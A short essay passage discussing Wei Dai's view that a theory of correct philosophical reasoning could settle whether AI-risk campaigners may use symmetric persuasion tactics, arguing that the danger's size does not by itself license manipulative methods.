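Dai hopes that people will eventually have a theory of what makes philosophical reasoning correct. Someone objected that many people would reject any such theory that contradicted their beliefs, and that only symmetric tactics would change their minds. Dai replied that what to do about these people is itself a philosophical question, which the theory could help answer. He wrote that it might justify symmetric tactics, or might lead to better methods that are asymmetric or ethical in some other way.

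This doesn't give today's campaigners permission to use whatever works. Dai was describing a decision for people who already understand good reasoning much better than we do, probably after a decades-long pause in AI development. A campaigner might answer that somebody has to win that pause first, and that only symmetric tactics can do it. But she would be relying on her judgement about when such tactics are justified, before anyone has the theory Dai thinks is needed to settle the question.

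Symmetric tactics can also be honest. Alexander's examples include documentaries, and a campaigner can show a true and moving film about a family harmed by AI without deceiving anyone, as long as she doesn't present that family's story as proof of what AI will do to everyone else. Dai's suggestion leaves open whether she should use more manipulative methods, and she can't settle that question by pointing to the size of the danger.
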